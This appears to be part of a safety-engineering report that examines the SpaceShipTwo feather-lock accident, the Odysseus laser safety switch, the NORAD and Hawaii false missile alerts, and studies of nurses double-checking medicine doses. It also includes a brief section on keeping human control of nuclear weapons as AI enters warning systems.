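*In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains why the crew had to open the locks during the climb, long before they needed the feather. If a lock jammed, they would have to come down without the feather, which became more dangerous the higher they went. Unlocking early let them discover a jam while they could still shut down the motor and glide home. They had to know whether the locks had opened by Mach 1.8 (1.8 times the speed of sound). Pilots of the earlier SpaceShipOne had unlocked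 the feather just before raising it, so unlocking during the climb was itself an added safety measure.

Unlocking too soon was also dangerous, because as the vehicle approached the speed of sound, the air pushed the tail upward with more force than the actuators could resist. Scaled's engineers knew this and relied on the locks to hold the feather down. At higher speeds the air pushed the tail down instead, so the locks were no longer necessary. The plan for the flight was to unlock at Mach 1.4.

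| Seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SpaceShipTwo leaves its carrier aircraft at about 46,400 feet |
| 2.5 | The rocket motor starts |
| 7.8 | The copilot calls out Mach 0.8, as planned |
| 9.3 | The copilot says "unlocking" and moves the lock handle; the display shows Mach 0.82 |
| 10.4 | Both locks are open |
| 11.5 | The feather begins to rise, though nobody has touched the feather handle |
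| 13 | The vehicle starts to break up |
| 23 to 26 | SpaceShipTwo would have reached Mach 1.4, according to later simulator tests |

The breakup killed the copilot and seriously injured the pilot, who was thrown clear and came down by parachute. A timeline published by SpaceRef gives the speed as about Mach 0.92 when the word "unlocking" was spoken. This is probably compatible with the figure of Mach 0.82, because the cockpit display had just switched from airspeed to ground speed and SpaceShipTwo was flying into a headwind. The reading dropped from 0.795 to 0.705 at the switch, so a displayed 0.82 would correspond to an airspeed of roughly 0.91.

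### The assumption about the pilot

Scaled's safety analysis had correctly classed an uncommanded movement of the feather during the climb as catastrophic. But Scaled assumed in its fault tree that the crew would open the locks at the right time. On that assumption, the feather could rise by itself only if the actuation systems on both sides failed. Scaled estimated that the probability of this was within its limit of one in a million and decided that the design needed no further protection. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 similarly left out programming errors.

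SpaceShipTwo's program manager told investigators that the company counted on the pilot "to do the right thing". The engineer who had developed the feather said nobody would unlock it unknowingly, because the handle had to go around a catch and took some force to move. This design protected against a bumped handle, but it didn't stop the copilot, who moved the handle deliberately and announced what he was doing.

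The copilot had also practiced in the simulator 112 times in under three months, with no report of unlocking early. Even if every run included the unlocking step, 112 runs without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 2.6%, at 95% confidence. The simulator was also easier than the flight, because it did not reproduce the vibration or acceleration and its lock handle took less force. He had flown under rocket power only once before, 18 months earlier.

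The vehicle's warnings covered only late unlocking. If the locks were still closed at Mach 1.5, the crew got a caution message, and at Mach 1.8 they had to abandon the flight. In the simulator, the message came less than three seconds after Mach 1.4. Four days before the accident, the copilot had unlocked after the message appeared in a simulator run, and the team discussed it with him. Nobody can know whether he was thinking of this during the accident flight, but the NTSB considered it possible that he was anxious to avoid aborting.

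The danger of unlocking early was much less prominent. The pilot's handbook gave Mach 1.4 as the speed for unlocking but did not warn that unlocking near the speed of sound could destroy the vehicle, and the simulator did not show what would happen. Investigators found only two documents involving the accident pilots that mentioned the excessive loads, an email from 2010 and a slide from 2011, and neither described the consequences as catastrophic. There was also a small physical sign of the danger in 2013, when the air briefly overpowered the actuators during a deliberately demanding test and moved the unlocked feather by 0.8 degrees.

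Federal rules required Scaled to analyze hazards from human error. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Scaled's analysis did not meet this requirement. It waived the requirement, although Scaled had not asked for a waiver. The FAA believed that other precautions would prevent such errors, but did not establish that they would protect against a single catastrophic mistake.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the SpaceShipTwo accident was Scaled's failure to protect against the possibility that "a single human error could result in a catastrophic hazard". It attributed the error itself to time pressure and to vibration and loads the copilot had not recently experienced.

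### When the first step is dangerous by itself

Suppose a copilot opens the locks too early on one flight in 1,000 and independently pulls the feather handle too early on one in 1,000. If the feather needed both acts to rise, it would rise too early once in a million flights. But near the speed of sound, opening the locks was enough to raise it, so the handle added no protection and the vehicle would break up once in 1,000 flights.

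This differs from the common cause at Goldsboro, where the bomber's break-up produced several signs of a deliberate drop. On SpaceShipTwo, the feather handle never moved, so there was no second confirmation, real or false, but the feather rose anyway.

Two sources of energy could raise the feather. Compressed air could do so only after the copilot had moved both handles, so it had two inhibits. The airflow over the tail could also raise it, and the locks were the only inhibit. By NASA's count, a catastrophic hazard needs three controls, but during this part of the climb there was only one. Designers therefore have to count inhibits separately for every source of energy that could drive the operation, including those present only in part of the mission.

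Designers can check a sequence by imagining that it stops after each step and asking whether the system would still be safe at every speed, height or temperature it will meet. Williams's airlock passes at its first step, because turning on a controller that has no settings does nothing to the door. SpaceShipTwo's unlocking step would have passed at Mach 1.4 but failed at Mach 0.9.

After the accident, Virgin Galactic took over the test program and installed an electromechanical inhibit to stop pilots from moving the lock handle by mistake during critical phases of flight. It also introduced a challenge-and-response procedure, in which the two pilots confirm safety-critical actions with each other. On the accident flight, the pilot did not check the unlocking speed because both men were too busy, and he did not know that the copilot had unlocked the feather.

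The NTSB had suggested other measures, including a message telling the crew when to unlock. A physical block seems clearly better, because a message would have helped only if the copilot had waited for it. The display already showed the correct information, and he acted from memory before the vehicle reached the right speed.

The new inhibit also had to let the crew unlock the feather when necessary. Virgin Galactic therefore designed it to leave the handle free if it fails, and gave the crew an electrical override and an independent mechanical one. Both require actions distinct from the normal movement of the handle. A nuclear weapon's strong link, by contrast, locks after a wrong signal, because an inert weapon is safe, while a spacecraft that can't raise its feather on the way down is unsafe. But a failed inhibit leaves the crew with the original design, so they need to know that it has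 failed and still have to unlock at the right speed.

### The laser that could not fire

Intuitive Machines, a Houston company, built Odysseus, which carried six NASA instruments. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Odysseus Moon Lander Is Powering Down After ‘Very Successful’ Mission*, NASA paid $118 million for the mission, which launched on February 15, 2024. A laser rangefinder was supposed to measure the lander's height during the descent on February 22.

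The lander's laser could injure people's eyes, so it had a switch that kept it from firing while technicians worked nearby. Before launch, someone should have set the switch to allow firing, but nobody did. SpaceQ's *Simple error could have resulted in Intuitive Machines mission failure* reports that Steve Altemus, the company's chief executive, said mission control could not change the switch once the lander was in space.

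The company found the problem by luck. SpacePolicyOnline's *IM's Odysseus Lunar Lander Not Upright After All* reports that adjustments had left Odysseus in an orbit that passed too close to the moon. The night before the landing, controllers tried to measure the lander's height with the laser, which did not fire. If the orbit had been better, they would have had no reason to try. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Odysseus lunar lander*, they would then have discovered the fault about five minutes before touchdown, too late to do anything about it.

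One of the NASA instruments on board was an experimental lidar, which measures distance and speed with laser beams. Its only purpose was to collect data on its own performance. AmericaSpace's *IM-1 Struggles With Communications After Tipping Over* (2024) describes how engineers from NASA and the company rewrote the navigation software to accept the lidar's measurements. They also had to allow for the lidar pointing in a different direction from the rangefinder. Odysseus made an extra orbit of the moon to give them time.

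The lidar was a better candidate for a backup than a second copy of the company's rangefinder because it came from a different organization and did not depend on the rangefinder's safety switch. A second copy would probably have had the same kind of switch, and whoever overlooked one before launch might well have overlooked both. But nobody had planned or tested the substitution before the flight, so it was more a matter of luck than a safety measure.

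### What the switch caused

Odysseus landed near the moon's south pole, within two or three kilometers of its target (Deseret News). It was the first American craft to land on the moon since 1972. It broke a landing leg and fell onto its side, which hampered communications (News4JAX, *NASA, Intuitive Machines held a conference on the first lunar landing mission*, 2024). NASA (2024) said at a briefing six days after the landing that the craft had still sent back more than 350 megabits of scientific data.

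The switch disabled the rangefinder and forced the hurried software change and the extra lap. Because of it, the mission also lost its planned photographs of the landing. A small device called EagleCam was supposed to drop off 30 seconds before touchdown and take them, but PBS's *NASA and Intuitive Machines hold briefing on first U.S. lunar landing* reports that controllers turned it off during the descent because of the navigation change.

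The switch did not cause the trouble with the orbit, which came first and led to the discovery of the switch problem. The missing rangefinder may have contributed to the fall, because a lander with poor information about its height or sideways speed is more likely to come down hard and break a leg. But a leg can also break on a rock or a slope when every instrument works, so the broken leg alone is not enough to blame the switch for the fall.

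### The price of an inhibit

The station rules distinguish between functions that must not work, because starting them at the wrong time is hazardous, and functions that must work, because failing to perform them is hazardous. Opening SpaceShipTwo's locks and firing Odysseus's laser each changed from the first kind to the second during the mission. The locks had to stay closed near the speed of sound and then open before Mach 1.8, while the laser had to stay off around technicians and then fire above the moon. Somebody had to remove the inhibit in between, and removing it too early or failing to remove it in time could do harm.

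On the ground, the laser's switch was a sensible application of least privilege. The lander's computer could not fire the laser at a technician, whatever command it received. After launch, the switch no longer protected anyone, but it still blocked the laser. A switch that controllers could release by radio would have avoided this, but a mistaken command could then have released it on the ground.

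Designers could instead have let the laser fire only after sensors showed that the lander had separated from its rocket. Weapons engineers became wary of relying on such signs after Goldsboro, but a rangefinder needs much less protection than a bomb. A false sign of separation on the ground would endanger someone only if the laser also received a command to fire while that person was in front of it.

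The simplest remedy would have been to check the switch before launch. The station rules require designers to monitor at least two of the three electrical inhibits when an accidental operation could be catastrophic. The monitoring is mainly meant to confirm that the inhibits are in place, but it can also show that somebody has forgotten to remove one. For Odysseus, this would have helped only before launch, while somebody could still reach the switch. NASA also warns that a monitor can report a false status or defeat the inhibit it monitors.

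Suppose crews forget to remove any one inhibit 0.5% of the time. With three independent inhibits, at least one would remain in place on about 1.5% of missions (1 − 0.995³). A final test that caught 90% of these mistakes would cut that to about 0.15%, below the 0.5% for a single inhibit without a test. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a team worried about blocked operations may do better to add a test than to use fewer inhibits.

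Such a test is itself risky, because it usually means briefly removing the inhibit. Technicians could test a laser by firing it into a cover. SpaceShipTwo's crew tested the feather locks by opening and closing them, including during the last ten minutes before release, while the vehicle hung beneath its carrier aircraft. The handbook warned that accidentally raising the feather during this test would probably destroy both aircraft.

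## False missile warnings, from NORAD in 1979 to Hawaii in 2018

Missile-warning systems rely on an officer to decide whether an attack shown on the screen is real, much as SpaceShipTwo's designers relied on a pilot to act at the right moment. Leveson wanted anyone in that position to have a source of information besides the computer. American officers had one in 1979 and 1980 and used it to reject several false attack warnings. In Hawaii in 2018, an officer acted on a single phone call and warned the whole state of a missile that did not exist.

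### A test that looked like an attack

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture went automatically to the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and the Pentagon's command center. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the incident in a top-secret memo to President Carter, attached to William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them and the satellites that detect the heat of a launch were working normally and showed nothing. Officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute because they received some sensor data directly, not only through NORAD's computers. By Brown's account, they concluded that the attack was false in less than six minutes.

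The picture came from software that simulated an attack in order to test NORAD's computers. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation had crossed from the test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. NORAD had requested a separate test computer before the accident, but the request failed for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force set up a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Separating the test computer is a simple way to limit its authority, since a computer with no connection to the live displays can't put a simulated attack on them.

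Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though neither the president nor the defense secretary was aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes, and Kimball (2019) says both forces were on full alert. Brown's memo was written closest to the events, but he also wanted to reassure the president. The memo is hard to reconcile with a later National Security Archive summary, in which NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens.

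### A faulty chip

NORAD sent the other command posts a constant stream of messages to check its lines to them. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. In common binary codes 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one stuck bit may have been enough to turn a line check into a report of 200 missiles. The Defense Department's later handbook calls for "safe" and "armed" to differ by at least four bits, which would rule out a one-bit difference in an arming command.

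The fault first appeared on May 28, for six seconds, and nobody took any alert action. It returned in the early hours of June 3. The sequence below comes from Brown's memo to Carter, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and the missile types come from Hart and Goldwater.

| Minutes after the first false display | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command sees 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | Within two minutes, it orders bomber crews to board and start their engines |
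| 6 | Strategic Air Command sees 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 | The Pentagon sees 200 submarine-launched missiles | A duty officer opens a conference call between the command posts |
| Soon after | 220 land-based missiles appear, all marked as having already landed | The duty officer raises the conference to a higher level; a command plane in the Pacific takes off |
| 32 | | The conference ends, and the bomber alert ends a minute later |

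NORAD's screens showed none of this because their data came by a different route. NORAD's officers could therefore tell the others there was no attack, but they couldn't see the others' screens.

Hart and Goldwater report that within minutes every command post had decided the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The last two clues were partly luck, because the chip inserted its 2s at random. The simulation of November 1979 was built to resemble an attack and appeared at several command posts at once, so they had to rely mostly on the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

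The explanation for June isn't quite complete. A chip that inserts 2s doesn't account for the 9,000 missiles that one command post saw on May 28. NORAD also couldn't get the suspect chip to fail again in tests, and Carter marked the statement reporting this with an exclamation point.

### How much the sensors add

False indications were routine. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 conferences, more than four a day, about events that were not threatening launches, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. NORAD's staff told the senators that faulty equipment also sent out false information two or three times a year.

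Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real surprise attack was 1 in 1,000 per year. With 2.5 false displays a year, a display showing an attack would be right about once in 2,500 times. If the sensors would miss a real attack 1% of the time and they detect nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 250,000. But if officers in a crisis put the yearly chance of attack at 1 in 10, the same display and silent sensors leave a chance of about 1 in 2,500, a hundred times higher. The National Security Archive summarizes a similar point by the political scientist Scott Sagan, that a false alarm at a time of serious tension with Moscow might have led to much more dangerous reactions. A crisis is itself a common cause of error across officers, because it makes all of them readier to believe the same false display.

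The sensors can also be wrong. On October 3, 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon (Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom, the military aide to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call about the warning, which made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

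The warning system used two kinds of sensor because few harmless events trigger both. Satellites detect the heat of a burning motor, while radars track a solid object. Even when both agree, people can misread what they show. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the range of possible paths for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A second sensor could have confirmed the launch, but only the rest of the flight could show where the missile was going.

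Test data can also get into the sensor network. A document from the National Security Archive describes a test in which a satellite ground station in Australia received a mistaken order to change a switch and sent out test data as if it were real. The test team recognized the mistake. An officer who didn't know about the test and checked the satellite feed directly would have seen what looked like confirmation, and only the radars would have shown that something was wrong.

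### Preparing before the check is finished

On June 3 the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their bombers before anyone knew whether the attack was real. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent. Bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape a submarine's missiles, starting the engines is reversible, and many more approvals stood between that step and an attack. A precaution that takes little effort and can be reversed needs less confirmation than a launch.

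Raising an alert as a precaution does little harm only if nobody else reacts to it. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter of a "tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and raise their alert level in response. An unnamed defense official would not rule it out. If they had, a single faulty chip would have led each side to see real signs of preparation by the other.

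Ending the alert also took much longer than recognizing the mistake, because the procedure offered no simple way to stand down. The Pentagon duty officer raised the conference to a higher level partly "as a way of terminating the incident", so that everyone would know there was no threat. But the higher level automatically set off further preparations. The Pacific command plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours.

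Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared on its displays. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. Even so, the Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again and took 17 minutes to end the alert. Its officers were following instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack.

The military then changed the instructions. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD paper from the National Security Archive, says the bombers would wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence, or until a sensor reported directly. A history released by the National Security Archive says the Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings without confirmation. NORAD stopped using the attack format for line checks, and the GAO reports that NORAD's commander now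 had to release every outgoing warning. Each change added a confirmation to a step that had not required one, which would cause some delay in a real attack.

The senators also recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of managing the response, and nobody they questioned opposed this. This is separation of privilege between organizations. It works only if the second organization has its own evidence, as NORAD did in June 1980.

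### The Hawaii alert

Just after 8 a.m. on January 13, 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. Pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, the supervisor played a recording over the telephone. According to the Federal Communications Commission's 2018 report, the recording opened and closed with the word "exercise" three times, but in between it included the sentence "This is not a drill", which belonged in a real alert. The incoming supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not ready to oversee it.

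One officer later wrote that they had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed a missile was coming. The officer selected the live alert from a menu and clicked yes when the software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" At 8:07, phones across Hawaii showed a warning to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile.

The agency knew within minutes that there was no missile. It canceled the alert at 8:12, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but did not tell people who had already received it that it was false. A correction went out on social media at 8:20. The agency had no prepared message for a false alarm and no procedure for sending one, so staff had to work out which kind of message to use, consult federal officials and write it. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

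### Slips and false beliefs

A slip is an action the person did not intend, such as clicking the wrong line in a menu. A confirmation prompt can catch a slip because it gives the person a chance to notice the mistake. It could not catch the error in Hawaii, because the officer meant to send a real alert and would sincerely answer yes when asked if they were sure. The officer wrongly believed the threat was real, and the prompt contained no information about whether it was.

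Officials at first said that an employee had chosen the wrong option by mistake. The confirmation prompt would have been weak protection even against such a slip, because the software used the same wording for tests and live alerts. An officer who meant to send a test would have expected the question and answered yes. A prompt that said "This will warn every phone in Hawaii of a real attack" would have been much better against a slip, but it would not have corrected the officer's false belief that the attack was real.

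To challenge the belief, the system would have needed information from another source. For example, it could have required a code that Pacific Command issued only after detecting a missile, or displayed a notice that a drill was in progress. Officers in 1979 had such information because radar showed no missiles, regardless of what anyone believed about the display.

Hawaii's main response was to require two authorized officers to approve every alert and every test. Supervisors also now receive advance notice of drills. A second officer who had heard the same recording would have been only partly independent. Others in the room heard the word "exercise" and understood that it was a drill, so requiring a second approval would probably have stopped this alert. But if the recording had left out "exercise", everyone in the room would have had the same false information, and a second approval would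 have added almost nothing. The second officer might also defer to a colleague who seemed certain. Calling Pacific Command back on a known number would have been a stronger check, though it would have delayed a real warning by perhaps a minute.

Delay matters because people need the warning to take shelter. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a rule that delays a real alert by five minutes uses up a quarter of that time. This makes the trade-off much harder than it is for a weapon in storage.

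The missing correction procedure is a separate problem, and in some ways a worse one. Designers tend to think about limits on starting an action and may forget that the same limits apply to undoing it. If Hawaii's two-officer rule also covers corrections, waiting for the second officer could delay the next correction. The Air Force's standard for weapon software deals with this by letting a single human action withdraw consent. Public alerts are harder, because a false all-clear during a real attack could also kill people. But the agency spent most of the 38 minutes deciding what to send and how, and it has since prepared a correction message, so a second officer might add only seconds.

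### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have begun to state that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this for the United States and China in Lima in November 2024. The following month, the annual American defense act made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred funding for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, though the United States and other countries voted against it.

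These commitments rule out a machine that launches by itself. They do less about a president who orders a launch because of a false warning, since that order would formally be a deliberate human act. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. That promise still leaves open what the person can check. On June 6, 1980, people were involved at every step of the response to a false warning, and they still started the bombers' engines for the second time in a week.

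Leveson's essay for the Nautilus Institute argues for keeping all AI, as well as unnecessary software, out of nuclear command, because nobody can currently show that an AI system deserves the trust the job requires. Many accidents happen because the person or program controlling a system has an incorrect model of its state, and complex software creates more ways for this to happen without any part failing. A 2005 analysis of America's missile defenses found some of these. In one scenario, a firing command meant for a test could reach a live launcher during the short time before the launcher reported that it was no longer connected only to simulators. In another, the commands to enable and disable firing traveled by different channels. If they arrived in the wrong order, the launcher would remain enabled after someone had called off the engagement.

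Leveson credits the absence of disasters so far mostly to conservative engineering. The warning system was less conservatively engineered than the weapons. By 1981 NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to the GAO, and it was years late. NORAD avoided disaster in 1979 and 1980 largely because officers could bypass the computers and check the sensors directly.

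People who favor more automation point to the shortage of time. Brown argued in a 1980 memo, published by the National Security Archive, that short missile flights made a "semi-automated" warning system necessary, with human safeguards built in. Supporters of AI extend the argument to today's larger volume of sensor data. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could improve commanders' decisions but must not make them. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further in their 2019 essay, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposing an AI-based system that would carry out responses decided in advance because they feared that an attack could leave a president too little time to decide.

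The records support the worry that leaders may have too little time to check a warning. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, recalled Brzezinski's account of being woken at 3 a.m. by a call from Odom reporting about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems somewhat more likely, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and 2,200 resembles the numbers the faulty chip produced, though 250 does not. The 1979 alarm took almost six minutes to resolve, and the formal process on June 3 took 32 minutes, slightly longer than the flight of a land-based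 missile.

The two sides assume different things about the person between the warning and the response. Leveson's position depends on that person having simple, trustworthy evidence and enough time to use it. Cotton's assumes that there is now too much evidence to absorb unaided, and that an AI summary will be accurate enough to save more time than checking it takes. Lowther and McGiffin assume that the person may have no useful time, in which case there would be no further check on a false warning that the machine mistook for a real one.

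Where AI is placed in a warning system probably matters more than whether the system uses it. If a program reads the sensors and provides a second assessment, officers still have the kind of evidence they used in 1979. But if every satellite and radar reading passes through the same program before anyone sees it, one error can produce both the warning and its apparent confirmation. Giving officers direct access to data from at least one satellite and one radar would avoid this, though they would still need a few minutes to check it.

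## Second-person checks in hospitals and in EU law

Hawaii now requires a second officer for every alert, but false missile alerts are too rare for anyone to measure how much that helps. Hospitals give medicines thousands of times a day, and many require a second nurse to check the riskier ones. Researchers can therefore observe these checks and count the errors they miss.

The practice of having a second nurse check a dose came from engineering. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, dates it to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the principle of redundancy without testing whether it reduced errors. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Children's Hospital Association, 2021) also traces it to theories of redundancy. In practice the second nurse is more like a second key than a backup, because the patient should not get the dose until both nurses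 agree.

*Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All of them required a second check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required one for medicines given to children. For controlled drugs, the check is also a security measure to stop staff from diverting them, and having a witness may deter theft even if it doesn't make the dose more accurate.

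### Primed and independent checks

In an independent check, the second nurse works from the prescription and the medicine, does any calculation alone, and only then compares answers. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the expected answer in advance. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe, says that it contains 5 units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague now expects to see 5 units, so if the first nurse has misread the prescription, they may both approve the wrong dose because of the same mistake.

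Whether a check is independent can depend on a few words. A medication safety officer who answered Halligan and colleagues' survey contrasted "can you check this morphine?" with "what is this?". Of the 82 policies, 63% mentioned that the check must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why independence matters.

### What happened on nine wards in Sydney

The most detailed observations come from a 2021 study by Westbrook and her colleagues in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. Between April and September 2016, observers shadowed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 patients. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's chart, without knowing whether anyone had double-checked the dose. The team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, but excluded timing errors.

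Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The policy described the process step by step, stressed independence and included a flow chart. The nurses nearly always did a second check, but they almost never did it the way the policy described.

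There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without one. A dose could contain several errors, and about 40% of doses contained at least one. After adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and wards, the researchers estimated that a second check lowered the odds of an error by 11%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit or with none. The result for the potential severity of errors was similar.

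The study is good evidence about primed checks, but it included only 36 independent checks, too few to analyze. It was also observational. If nurses mostly skipped the check for doses they thought were easy, the unchecked doses would have looked safer than average, hiding some of the benefit of checking.

The second check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one 416 times. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the unchecked doses, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. All but seven of the optional checks were primed, so even a primed check may help when a nurse has a reason to ask for it. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, perhaps because they were unsure. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in ways that the researchers did not measure.

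### Reviews and earlier trials

*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found only one randomized trial on working wards, a study in an Australian geriatric unit published in 1992. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. The second nurse added about 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, or about 20 hours per error prevented.

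The trial relied on charts and incident reports, which miss many errors. Observers in Sydney found roughly 700 errors per 1,000 doses. Differences in patients and definitions can hardly explain a gap of more than two hundredfold. The 29% reduction could still be right if the trial missed the same share of errors in both groups.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

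Simulations let researchers plant known errors and record who finds them. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that 54% of nurses working alone and all of the pairs noticed a wrong vial, while 9% of nurses working alone and 33% of the pairs noticed a wrong dose. However, only the pairs handled insulin, and nurses may be more careful with it whether or not a second check is required.

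Researchers can also test the rule by removing it. Westbrook cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, reported errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not rise significantly. This is stronger evidence against a large effect than a small one, because staff report only a fraction of errors and few errors kill anyone or prolong a stay.

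*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian neonatal units. Units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. If the checks explained the higher odds, units with no second check should have done worst, but they did not differ significantly from units that checked everything. Differences in how readily staff report errors, or in how sick the babies are, seem at least as likely to explain the higher odds.

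### A direct test of independence

In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran the trial that was still needed after the Sydney study. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals for 41 simulations. In each, two nurses gave sets of medicines containing planted errors, alternating in random order between checking alone and doing a proper independent double check.

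The last column below was calculated, not measured in the trial. It gives the share of errors that two nurses would find if each found as many errors as a nurse working alone and their misses were unrelated.

| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Found with an independent double check | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
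| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, adding a second nurse helped, but only about half as much as it would have if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. In the common-cause formula from the start of the report, this gives a shared portion of about 60% overall and about 30% for the experienced nurses. These values are rough because the formula assumes equally good checkers and counts any drop in effort as a shared failure. If 60% is close, extra nurses could cut missed errors by at most 40%, however many were added.

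Among the less experienced nurses, two nurses found fewer errors than one, so no value fits. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the trial provides no evidence that a second check helped them.

The trial shows what independent checks can achieve when nurses do them. The benefit is probably smaller on a real ward, where errors are rarer and interruptions more common. The nurses told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on busy wards.

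### Why two nurses miss the same error

Part of the explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. In the 2026 trial, less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. Westbrook also writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs, which is compatible with the overall improvement if the 10% describes each nurse's own performance. The second nurse adds protection only after making up for the effort lost to social loafing.

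A second approval also adds almost no protection if the person giving it feels unable to refuse, as can happen when the two people differ in rank. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. ISMP describes nurses who suspect an error but let a colleague talk them out of it.

Frequent checks also become routine. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were already present when the nurses double-checked the medicine, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step together without noticing the error.

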